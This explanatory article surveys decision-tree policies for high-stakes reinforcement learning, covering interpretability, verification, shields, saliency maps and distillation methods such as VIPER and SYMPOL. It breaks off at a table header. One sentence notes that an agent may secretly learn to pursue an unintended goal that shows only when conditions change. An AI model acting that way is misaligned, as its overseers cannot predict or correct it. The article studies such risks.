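# Decision-tree policies for high-stakes reinforcement learning: the case for them and what they offer over neural policies

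## What is a decision-tree policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. Most current systems store that rule in a neural network, a large collection of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. A decision-tree policy instead consists of nested yes/no tests, with an action at the end of each path. A person can read a small tree from top to bottom and check it, so some researchers want to use such trees where a wrong action is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, finance, industrial control and nuclear fusion.

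Suppose a controller manages the water level in a tank. Water flows in at a rate the controller cannot choose, and a valve lets water out. At each step the controller reads the state, which consists of the level h, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and the inflow q, from 0 to 0.2 per step. The action is the amount to drain during the step, which can be 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The next level is h + q minus the amount drained, and the inflow takes some new value. The designer also supplies a reward, a number that scores each step. Suppose it is 1 for every step that ends without an overflow, minus the amount drained, since drained water is wasted.

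Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the return, which is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Maximizing the reward of each step separately would be a mistake here, because keeping the valve shut earns the most at every step until the one in which the tank overflows. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) uses the usual form of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward of the first step and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, three steps that earn 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 contribute 0.8 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.339. Because the inflow is partly random, one policy is better than another if its average return is higher.

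A neural policy for the tank would take h and q as inputs and pass them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the sum through a curve. The last layer gives a score for each of the three actions. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses two layers of 64 units as its standard network, which for two inputs and three actions comes to 4,547 learned numbers. None of these numbers has to represent anything like "the tank is nearly full". An engineer could print them all, work out one decision with a calculator, and still have little idea what the network does when the level is somewhat higher. Larger networks are even harder to understand, and *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian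 and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty to their millions of parameters and the nonlinear functions between them.

### The tank as a tree

Here is a decision-tree policy for the same tank:

- If h is above 0.7, drain 0.2.
- Otherwise, if q is above 0.1, drain 0.1.
- Otherwise, drain nothing.

Each test sits at a decision node, and the node at the top is the root. The numbers 0.7 and 0.1 are thresholds. The three endpoints, which carry the actions, are leaves. The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, in this case two.

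Take a state with h = 0.8 and q = 0.05. The level is above 0.7, so the controller drains 0.2 and the inflow never comes into it. The level drops to 0.65. Now let the inflow jump to 0.15. The level is no longer above 0.7, so the inflow decides, and since 0.15 is above 0.1 the controller drains 0.1. That brings the level to exactly 0.7, which does not count as "above 0.7", so if the inflow stays where it is the controller drains 0.1 again. (These are the three steps whose rewards went into the sum above.)

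The possible states fill a rectangle that measures 1 along h and 0.2 along q. The leaves divide it as follows.

| Level h | Inflow q | Action | Area of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.7, up to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | drain 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0 to 0.7 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 | drain 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.1 | drain nothing | 0.07 |

The areas add up to 0.2, the area of the whole rectangle, because the leaf regions cover it without overlapping. This holds for any tree. The root receives every state, and each test has exactly one answer for a given state, so it splits the region that reaches it into two pieces with no overlap or gap. With more variables, the rectangles become boxes in more dimensions, and every state still lands in exactly one box. *VESPA* (2026), a method for verifying tree policies, relies on this partition, in which a tree with L leaves yields L leaf regions with a single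 action in each.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, turn the same fact into a formula. The policy is a sum over all leaves, in which they multiply each leaf's action by an indicator that equals 1 if the state lies in that leaf's region and 0 if it does not. For the tank that gives

action = 0.2 × [h > 0.7] + 0.1 × [h ≤ 0.7 and q > 0.1] + 0 × [h ≤ 0.7 and q ≤ 0.1],

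and only one of the brackets is ever 1.

Conversely, a binary tree with tests of the form "this variable is below c" can represent any axis-aligned division of the state space, as *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) notes in its work on shields (filters that restrict a controller to safe actions). More than one tree can represent the same division. If the tank's controller tested the inflow first, it would need to test the level on both branches, so it would have four leaves instead of three but drain the same amounts in every state. Some of a tree's size can therefore come from how its tests are arranged.

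A leaf can also hold a set of actions, as in *Uppaal Coshy*. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses trees for policies that allow more than one action in a state. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) prefer one action per leaf in *dtControl 2+ε*, because this makes the tree smaller and easier to read.

### Trees that are harder to read

Each test in the tank's tree compares a single variable with a threshold. Such splits are called axis-aligned because they cut the state space parallel to its axes. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of variables. For the tank, a sensible oblique test would be "h + q is above 0.8", which holds whenever the level would pass 0.8 with the valve shut. This cut runs diagonally across the rectangle, and an axis-aligned tree could only approximate it with a staircase of small boxes, so one oblique test can replace many ordinary ones.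 An oblique test is easy to read when the sum has a clear meaning, as h + q does here, but a weighted sum of seventeen sensor readings in different units probably has none.

Soft trees give up the yes/no answer. In an ordinary tree, the output of a node is μ times the output of one branch plus (1 − μ) times the output of the other, where μ is 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that one branch always drops out. The soft version that Silva and colleagues train lets μ take any value in between:

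μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the state, β holds a weight for each variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. Suppose the root of the tank's tree were soft, with all its weight on the level, φ = 0.7 and α = 20. At a level of 0.72, μ is about 0.6. The leaf "drain 0.2" then gets 60 per cent of the say and the other branch gets the remaining 40. When all the nodes are soft, every state reaches every leaf to some degree, and the boxes are gone.

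A soft tree is easier to train because its output changes smoothly as the thresholds move, so gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works on it too. To make the trained tree readable, Silva and colleagues harden it. At each node they keep only the variable with the largest weight and rescale the threshold to match, and at each leaf they keep one action. The hardened tree is a different policy from the one they trained, and according to Vos and Verwer it usually performs significantly worse.

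An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Ernst and colleagues average 50 of them in most of their experiments. Each tree may be simple, but a reader has to follow 50 paths to explain a single action and overlay 50 different divisions of the state space to understand the whole policy. (Two trees with three boxes each can already produce nine pieces.) Marton and colleagues exclude ensembles from their study for this reason. Vos and Verwer have a similar complaint about trees whose leaves contain linear formulas instead of plain actions. A person can therefore hope to read only a single, small tree with hard tests, most of them on one variable.

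### How soon a tree outgrows its reader

Each additional layer can double the number of leaves, so a full tree of depth d has 2^d of them. At depth 4 that is 16, the limit that Vos and Verwer set to keep their trees interpretable. At depth 10 it is 1,024, which is also the cap that Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, put on trees trained to imitate neural policies. At ten seconds per leaf, a person could read 16 leaves in less than three minutes, but 1,024 would take nearly three hours, and by the end the reader would no longer remember the first hundred clearly. A full tree of depth 15 would take about 91 hours.

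A single decision stays easy to follow as the tree grows. In a tree of depth 10, a state passes through at most ten comparisons, which anyone can check by hand. But "transparent in principle" is an ambiguous phrase, because the work of tracing one state grows with the tree's depth, while the work of understanding the whole policy grows with the number of leaves. Ringer and Tokic ask for policies that can be understood as a whole, "compact enough to read and simulate, not only explicit in form". They also found that trees grow well beyond what a task requires unless their size is limited. CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, needs only a small tree, and one of their pruning steps cut its tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

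Kinská and colleagues give a less trivial example of pruning, in which a robot has to cross a hillside grid to a repair site without hitting an obstacle. At each move, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south. An exact tree for the best controller had 33 nodes. Dropping choices that make no difference, such as those for squares the robot never visits, reduced it to 21. When they accepted a loss of at most 0.001 in the probability of success, five nodes were enough, as many as in the tank's tree. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top border, right to the edge, and then down. This is slightly more dangerous than the best controller, because the robot sometimes climbs where it should have moved sideways and may slide into an obstacle.

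The choice of tests matters as well as their number. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a policy for picking fruit that came out as a tree with 15 layers, which it calls "not particularly helpful". The tree could not test which kind of fruit had the most left, and Storm, the software that computed the policy, had made arbitrary choices that no small tree could reproduce. Both problems had to be fixed. Once that test was added, a new search for a policy that fits a small tree succeeded within a minute, and the rule was roughly to pick whichever kind is most plentiful.

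The number of leaves is a rough guide to how easy a tree is to interpret. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) assumes that smaller trees are easier to interpret, and describes an early chess program whose explanation was a decision tree so complicated that chess experts had trouble following it. Ringer and Tokic are more cautious, saying that a larger tree with familiar variables may be more readable than a smaller one with unfamiliar variables.

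### Reading, testing and proving

Checking a decision-tree policy can mean inspection, exhaustive testing or verification. Inspection means reading the policy's rules and judging whether they make sense. Exhaustive testing means checking every leaf region, which covers all states rather than a sample. Verification means proving that the policy meets a stated property for every state in a given set, relative to a model of the environment.

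In the tank example, an engineer inspecting the rules might ask why the valve stays shut at a level of 0.7 and an inflow of 0.1. A tester could check the three boxes to confirm that the valve never stays shut at a level above 0.7. Finding out whether the tank can ever overflow requires verification, because the answer also depends on how the level changes from step to step, which the tree doesn't describe. Although the three boxes can be listed, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) points out that the states in a continuous state space cannot, so checking them one at a time won't settle the question.

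A tree that is too large to inspect can still be small enough to verify. Marton and colleagues report 1,000 nodes for the trees from VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method, compared with an average of 50 for their own. They conclude that such large trees are suited to systematic verification rather than interpretation.

### From value estimates to policies

Researchers used trees in reinforcement learning well before they used deep neural networks; Roth and colleagues trace attempts to learn tree policies back to 1991. In 2005 Ernst and colleagues instead used trees to estimate the Q-function, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. Their agent works from a fixed batch of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the first round, it fits trees to predict the immediate reward. In each later round, it fits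 trees to predict the reward plus γ times the highest value that the previous round's trees predict for any action in the next state. After the last round, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

The trees in that scheme hold estimates, and the policy is only a comparison between them. Ernst and colleagues valued trees for their speed and their robustness to noise and irrelevant variables. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues made the tree itself the policy. They trained a neural network and then extracted from it a single tree with actions at its leaves. They argued that trees can represent complex behaviour but have enough structure to make proofs practical. Readability was not their main concern, but Roth and colleagues made it central a year later. They wanted people to read the same tree that chooses the actions, not a separate explanation produced afterwards.

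## Why is an unreadable policy a problem when mistakes are costly?

Proponents of readable policies argue that even a network that performs well is a problem when mistakes are costly. A high average return is weak evidence of how the network behaves in rare states, and simulation covers only the trajectories that someone sampled. An operator who cannot read the policy cannot predict what the controller will do in the remaining cases, correct it or answer for it. Because an explanation produced afterwards may misdescribe the network, proponents conclude that the policy itself should be readable when the stakes are high.

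In medicine, a wrong action can send home a patient who needs intensive care. A trading policy can lose a fund's capital before anyone steps in. In a chemical plant, a wrong valve setting can start a fire. In a fusion reactor, losing control of the plasma can damage the wall around it.

### What averages and samples miss

Suppose a policy for the water tank causes one overflow in every 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The tank's reward subtracts one point for an overflow, so the average return falls by only 0.0001 from around 900, too little for anyone to notice. Raising the penalty to a million points would lower the true average by 100, but an engineer would see that drop only if an overflow occurred during testing, and there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1000) that 1,000 simulated episodes would contain none.

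Running more simulations is a good way to check for moderately rare failures, provided that the simulated inflows follow the same pattern as the real ones. About 30,000 episodes without an overflow, which a fast simulator can easily run, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the overflow rate is below one in 10,000. However, the states that matter most are often those that the designers didn't think to simulate. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) cites a warning that models fitted to the same data, with similarly high test scores, can still give different outputs on inputs unlike that data. Two networks with the same return may therefore act differently in an emergency. An agent may also have learned to pursue something other than the intended goal, which shows only once conditions change.

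Sometimes more testing wouldn't help. Brown and Petrik (2018), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*, retell a case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where researchers trained neural networks and decision trees to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The neural networks did best on the test data. But when the researchers read the trees' rules, they found that patients with asthma would be sent home under them, although asthma makes complications much more likely. The hospital had always sent these patients to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they almost never developed complications, so asthma looked harmless in the records. More test records from the same hospital would have shown the same pattern and made the dangerous rule seem better supported.

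These models predicted outcomes and didn't control a treatment step by step, so the case is only an analogy for reinforcement learning. Recognising the rule as absurd also required medical knowledge, and readers might have missed a less obvious error.

### Predicting, correcting and answering for a controller

If the tank's operator wants more spare capacity before a storm, she can lower the tree's first threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, knowing that this changes the action only at levels above 0.6 and up to 0.7. Retraining a network to drain earlier could also change what it does at a level of 0.3, and she would have to search for such side effects. She could do so by plotting the network's action for every state, because the tank has only two variables, but this wouldn't be possible with seventeen. Marton and colleagues make the same case for safety-critical systems in general, where seeing clearly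 how a policy makes decisions helps operators to monitor it, intervene and debug it. Silva and colleagues add that people in healthcare and aviation must be able to follow step-by-step procedures or hold machines accountable.

An operator may also know things that the model doesn't take into account. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that judges in the United States use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. The score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the final score has little chance of spotting it.

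Responsibility doesn't require a readable rule. An airline answers for its pilots without being able to inspect their reasoning, and a company could likewise accept liability for a neural policy with a good record. Rudin replies that firms selling opaque models often face no consequences when a prediction is wrong, and compares them to the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. But better liability rules could address those incentives without any change to the model. The same problem can also arise with a simple model that is kept secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would be fairly easy to interpret if its makers published it, and a decision tree wouldn't help an operator either if the vendor kept it secret.

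### Why not explain the network afterwards?

A post-hoc explanation would let people keep the network and read an account of its decisions. The most common kind is a surrogate, a simple model trained to reproduce the network's outputs. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that always matched the network could replace it. If the surrogate matches 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is false, and the user can't tell which.

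*ReShap* (2026) uses the standard measure of this match, called fidelity:

F = (number of states in S where the surrogate and the network choose the same action) / (number of states in S).

The result depends on the set S. If S consists of states that the agent visited, rare states again have very little effect on it. For example, if the tank's level is above 0.95 in 1 per cent of visited states, a surrogate could be wrong in every one of those states and still have a fidelity of 0.99.

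A surrogate can even match the original model's outputs while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin rejects this inference because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race where the original model uses age and criminal history.

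Decision trees can have this problem too. If engineers extract a tree from a neural policy but leave the network in control, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and Brown and Petrik warn that insights from it may not apply to the original policy. The tree avoids Rudin's objection only if it replaces the network and chooses the actions.

#### Saliency maps

Other explanations point to what influenced the network instead of imitating it. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One way to find these parts is to blur one patch at a time. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used these maps to explain agents that play Atari video games. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

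They then tested three such claims, using versions of the games whose internal state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map did light up around the tunnel. If the claim were true, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right.

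The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the maps barely changed. Correlations between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. In a third test, moving enemies closer to the player barely affected the enemies' saliency, although watching the maps had suggested that it would.

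They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. The experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they show that the maps can mislead, but not how often. Later work hasn't overturned this conclusion. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on such agents as mainly exploratory, and tries to make the maps a more systematic tool.

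*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines when an explanation that scores the relevance of inputs is faithful. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes those inputs, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The Amidar maps fail the first condition. Blurring part of the screen may violate the second, because the agent never saw blurred screens in training and its response to them may mean little.

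#### Explanations in plain language

More recent systems let a large language model run several explanation tools and summarise their output in prose. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested such explanations on three policies for the survival game Crafter, one trained to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the policy would do if the state were changed in a specific way. The researchers then made those changes, ran the policy and counted the correct predictions.

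| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs, no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after checking claims against the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model made the explanations much easier to read but no more accurate. Only direct checks on the policy improved accuracy, and even then more than half of the predictions failed. Kim and colleagues caution that the test questions are drawn from each explanation and vary in difficulty, so the scores are suited to comparing methods, not to measuring the share of statements that are true.

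#### Can an explanation be incomplete but right?

Rudin's argument is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. The ideal gas law, for instance, is useful even though it ignores the forces between molecules. But engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and can avoid relying on it there, while someone using a surrogate usually doesn't know when the surrogate fails.

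A partial explanation can also be exactly right. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the states around a given state and reports the connected region in which the agent's action stays the same, along with the smallest changes to the state that would change the action. Both results come directly from the policy, not from a surrogate that could be wrong. The method works in games with discrete states. It explains one decision at a time, so someone who wants to know whether the policy ever does something dangerous would still have to choose the right states to examine.

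### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. This matters because a much better network might be worth the risk even if explanations of it are unreliable. On data from a Florida county, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results led her team to correct the data, which improved their predictions by more than that.

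Rudin's examples are predictions from tables with meaningful columns, where she expects simple models to do well. Control over many steps is a different problem, and Silva and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretable methods could not match deep reinforcement learning, a gap they set out to close. Rudin's proposed policy allows for such cases because it would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require vendors to report how well interpretable methods perform. She also accepts that readable models take more computation and more expert time to build. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) reports a further doubt, that hospitals have used accurate, readable models too rarely to show that they help in practice.

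### Three ways to keep the network

Doctors prescribe lithium although nobody can fully explain why it works, because trials show that it does. London uses this kind of case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to question the demand for explainable medical software. The objection is serious, and it also weakens the case for trees, since a readable policy needs a trial too. But a drug trial tests a fixed treatment on patients like those who will later receive it, while a policy chooses a different action in each state and may meet states that no trial contained. A trial also measures mainly an average effect, so it can miss rare failures, just as average return does. Some systems, such as fusion reactors, are too few for a large randomised trial. The objection is strongest where cases are plentiful, errors show up quickly and a doctor makes the final decision. Similarly,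 *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every opaque tool in medicine.

Engineers could also leave the network in charge and add a shield that blocks unsafe actions. For the tank, one rule is enough. If the policy's action would bring the level above 1, the shield drains 0.2 instead. The level starts at 1 or below and the inflow is at most 0.2, so the next level can't exceed 1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1. The tank will never overflow, even if the network chooses terrible actions. If an overflow is the only costly mistake, there is much less reason to read the policy.

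The guarantee fails if the inflow reaches 0.25 or the valve sticks, and it covers only the danger someone specified. A shielded network could still empty the tank. In medicine, a shield can cap a dose, but it's much harder to write a rule that blocks every unsuitable treatment. A backup controller can also make the combined system harder to follow. *xSRL* (2024) tested explanations of agents patched with a separate safety policy, checking among other things whether the explanations correctly identified which policy was in control. For one of the agents it could explain best, the score on that check was 59.2 per cent.

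Researchers can also trace what the units inside a network respond to, and switch some of them off to see how the behaviour changes. This examines the network that acts rather than a copy, but it is hard to know whether the resulting account is correct. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody independently knows the true mechanism of a deep network, so there is nothing to check the account against. They recall a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose design was fully known. Even with unlimited data, the tools produced patterns that looked meaningful but didn't recover how the chip was organised.

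Those were tools for studying brains, and methods made for neural networks may do better. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console so that such methods can be tried on a machine whose workings are known. A control network with a few thousand parameters may also be easier to understand than a microprocessor. But a partial account, even a correct one, leaves open what the network does in states nobody examined. If researchers could produce a complete account that a person can read, the network would be a readable policy too, and readability would be no reason to replace it with a tree.

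## How is a good tree obtained, and how much performance does it lose?

A tree can replace a neural network only if researchers can find a small tree that performs well. On simple control tasks they usually can, with little or no loss in performance. But in a recent comparison on simulated robots with many joints, trees achieved only about half of the network's return. A crude search method can also produce a tree ten times larger than necessary.

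### Why trees are hard to train

Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how the result would change if each of its parameters moved slightly. In a tree, a slight move usually changes nothing. Suppose the water level in the tank is 0.72 and the tree's first threshold is 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.71 or 0.719 leaves the action at "drain 0.2", but at 0.72 the action switches to whatever the other branch prescribes. The slope is zero on both sides of that jump, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. Choosing which variable to test is harder still, because there is no halfway point between testing the level and testing the inflow.

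Trying every tree soon becomes impossible. If the tank's designer allowed nine thresholds for each of the two variables, there would be 18 possible tests and 472,392 ways to fill in a full tree of depth 2. At depth 3 there would be about 4 trillion, and at depth 4 about 3 × 10²⁶. Many of these trees behave identically, but Kinská and colleagues note that constructing a minimal tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

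In supervised learning, decision trees are usually built greedily. Given a list of examples with the right answers, the standard algorithm, CART, picks the single test that best separates the answers, splits the list in two, and repeats the process on each part. It never revisits earlier tests, so a poor first test stays in the tree, but the method is fast and usually works well. Reinforcement learning provides rewards rather than right answers, so CART can't be applied until someone supplies a list of examples with the right actions.

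### Copying a trained network

Distillation trains a tree to imitate a neural policy, called the teacher. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, records what the teacher does in each state it visits and fits a tree to those records. Its weakness is that the tree's mistakes lead to states the teacher never visited. For example, if the teacher always keeps the tank level below 0.8, the records don't show the tree how to recover when it lets the level rise to 0.95.

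The DAgger algorithm solves this by letting the tree control the system while the teacher only labels the states the tree reaches. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, adds a weight for each state:

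1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a sample from all the records so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
3. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
4. Let this tree control the system for several episodes, and label each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken.
5. Add these states to the records and return to step 2.
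6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best in validation.

Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from following the teacher from s onward. The weight is therefore the largest loss in expected return that a single wrong action in that state could cause.

Suppose an overflow ends the episode, so the agent loses all later rewards, and the teacher's estimates for two states of the tank are as follows.

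| State | Q, drain nothing | Q, drain 0.1 | Q, drain 0.2 | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0.3, inflow 0.05 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Level 0.95, inflow 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

In the first state, the worst mistake wastes a little water, but in the second, only the largest drain prevents an overflow. If 98 of 100 recorded states resemble the first and two resemble the second, a tree with a single leaf, "drain nothing", agrees with the teacher 98 per cent of the time and will soon flood the tank. With the weights, the ordinary states count for 98 × 0.2 = 19.6 and the critical ones for 2 × 8.9 = 17.8, so the single leaf agrees with the teacher on only about 52 per cent of the weighted sample. CART will therefore search for a test that separates the two kinds of state.

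Bastani and colleagues also prove that ranking policies by how often they disagree with the teacher can put the worse one first. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward lies behind a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit, so it passes the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the teacher.

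The weight is a cautious estimate because it is based on the worst action in a state rather than the one the tree would take. A state with one disastrous action gets a high weight even if every other action is fine and almost any tree would handle it. The theoretical guarantee for this weighting doesn't extend to trees, since it requires a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for them. VIPER uses CART instead, so how well it works has to be tested experimentally.

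Its best-known experiment uses Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the image. These are the smallest trees that reached a given score.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

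The weighting made the tree that achieved a perfect score of 21 in Pong about ten times smaller. Both methods needed a much larger tree to gain the last point, and VIPER needed six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20. Someone who wanted a readable Pong player might reasonably accept the lower score.

The benefit of the weighting seems to depend on the task. Marton and colleagues limited trees to a depth of 5 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and VIPER scored 457 out of 500, compared with 446 for an unweighted version. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the unweighted version scored slightly higher. Kohler and colleagues, however, found the weighted version best on Atari games, which include Pong. This makes sense if a few moments decide such games, while nearly every moment matters about equally in balancing a pole.

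### Information loss

Distilling a policy into a tree, or hardening a soft tree, produces a different policy from the one that reinforcement learning optimised. Marton and colleagues measured the information loss, which is the drop in return when the trained policy is converted into a readable tree. In the table below, each cell gives the return of the trained policy, followed by that of the readable tree. The last column shows SYMPOL, their method, which trains a readable tree from the start.

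| Task | Network, copied into a tree of depth 8 | Soft tree, then hardened | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 | −79 → −80 |
| LunarLander | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 | −9 → −57 |
| MountainCar, continuous (rock a car out of a valley) | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 | 87 → 94 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance an arm) | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 | −305 → −323 |

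SYMPOL's two numbers differ only because they come from different test episodes. Marton and colleagues summarise the losses with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. Anything above 0.8 counts as large. The average d is 2.5 for the copied trees of depth 8, 3.1 for the hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average is near zero because an improvement on MountainCar cancels small drops elsewhere. Without MountainCar it would be about 0.24, which is still small.

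Low information loss doesn't guarantee a high return. SYMPOL's LunarLander tree scored −57 in testing, while the network scored 241. The designers know exactly which policy they trained, but that policy lands badly. A distilled tree with a large information loss still shows accurately how the agent acts, as long as the tree is deployed in place of the network.

### Training the tree directly

#### SYMPOL

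SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses hard yes/no tests when the tree acts but treats them as smooth when calculating how to improve them. At each node, it subtracts the threshold from the variable, applies the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the difference z, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. If the tank's level is 0.72 and the threshold is 0.7, the curve gives about 0.505. This rounds to 1, so the tank drains 0.2, as it would under an ordinary tree.

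SYMPOL rounds only in the forward pass. In the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding, so the slope with respect to the threshold is about −0.25 instead of zero. If draining 0.2 turned out worse than expected, the update raises the threshold. After enough such updates, the threshold passes 0.72 and the action changes. This approximation is called a straight-through gradient. An update can make the tree worse because the slope comes from a smooth function that the tree never uses.

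SYMPOL treats the choice of variable similarly. Each node keeps a score and a separate threshold for every variable. Only the variable with the highest score enters the test, but the backward pass adjusts all the scores, so a node can switch from testing the level to testing the inflow during training. Because each node tests only one variable at a time, the tree is an ordinary, axis-aligned tree throughout training and needs no conversion at the end.

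Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because a change to the test at the top can send every state down a different path. To counter this, Marton and colleagues collect more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. They also use a neural network during training to estimate how good each state is, but only the tree chooses actions, so the policy is no harder to read. A million steps of training take less than 30 seconds on average.

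The trees start with 255 nodes, and removing redundant tests leaves about 50 on average. They match the network on CartPole and come close on Acrobot and MountainCar, but they fall behind on Pendulum and far behind on LunarLander. They do better in grid worlds, where the state consists of facts such as whether there is lava in the next square. In the larger of two puzzles that require finding a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.799 for a copied tree of depth 8 and 0.760 for the network. Marton and colleagues conclude that their method suits such categorical tasks and may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships. This is a significant limitation for controlling plasmas or chemical reactors, which are physical systems.

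#### DTPO

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, needs no gradients inside the tree. It begins with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. It runs this policy for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. For each state visited, it then records slightly improved probabilities, for example 0.6 instead of 0.5 for an action that worked well. These probabilities give CART the right answers it needs to fit a completely new tree. DTPO keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective, and repeats the process up to 1,500 times. Every tenth round, it tests a version of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and at the end it returns the best of these versions.

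Each round builds a new tree, so a bad test near the top can be replaced. But what the old tree learned carries over only through the latest batch of experience, so a small batch would make the policy lose some of it.

Vos and Verwer compared trees from DTPO and VIPER, limited to 16 leaves, with neural networks trained with DQN and PPO. DQN learns Q-values and serves as VIPER's teacher. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly, as DTPO does. The table shows average returns over three training runs for seven of their 17 tasks.

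| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
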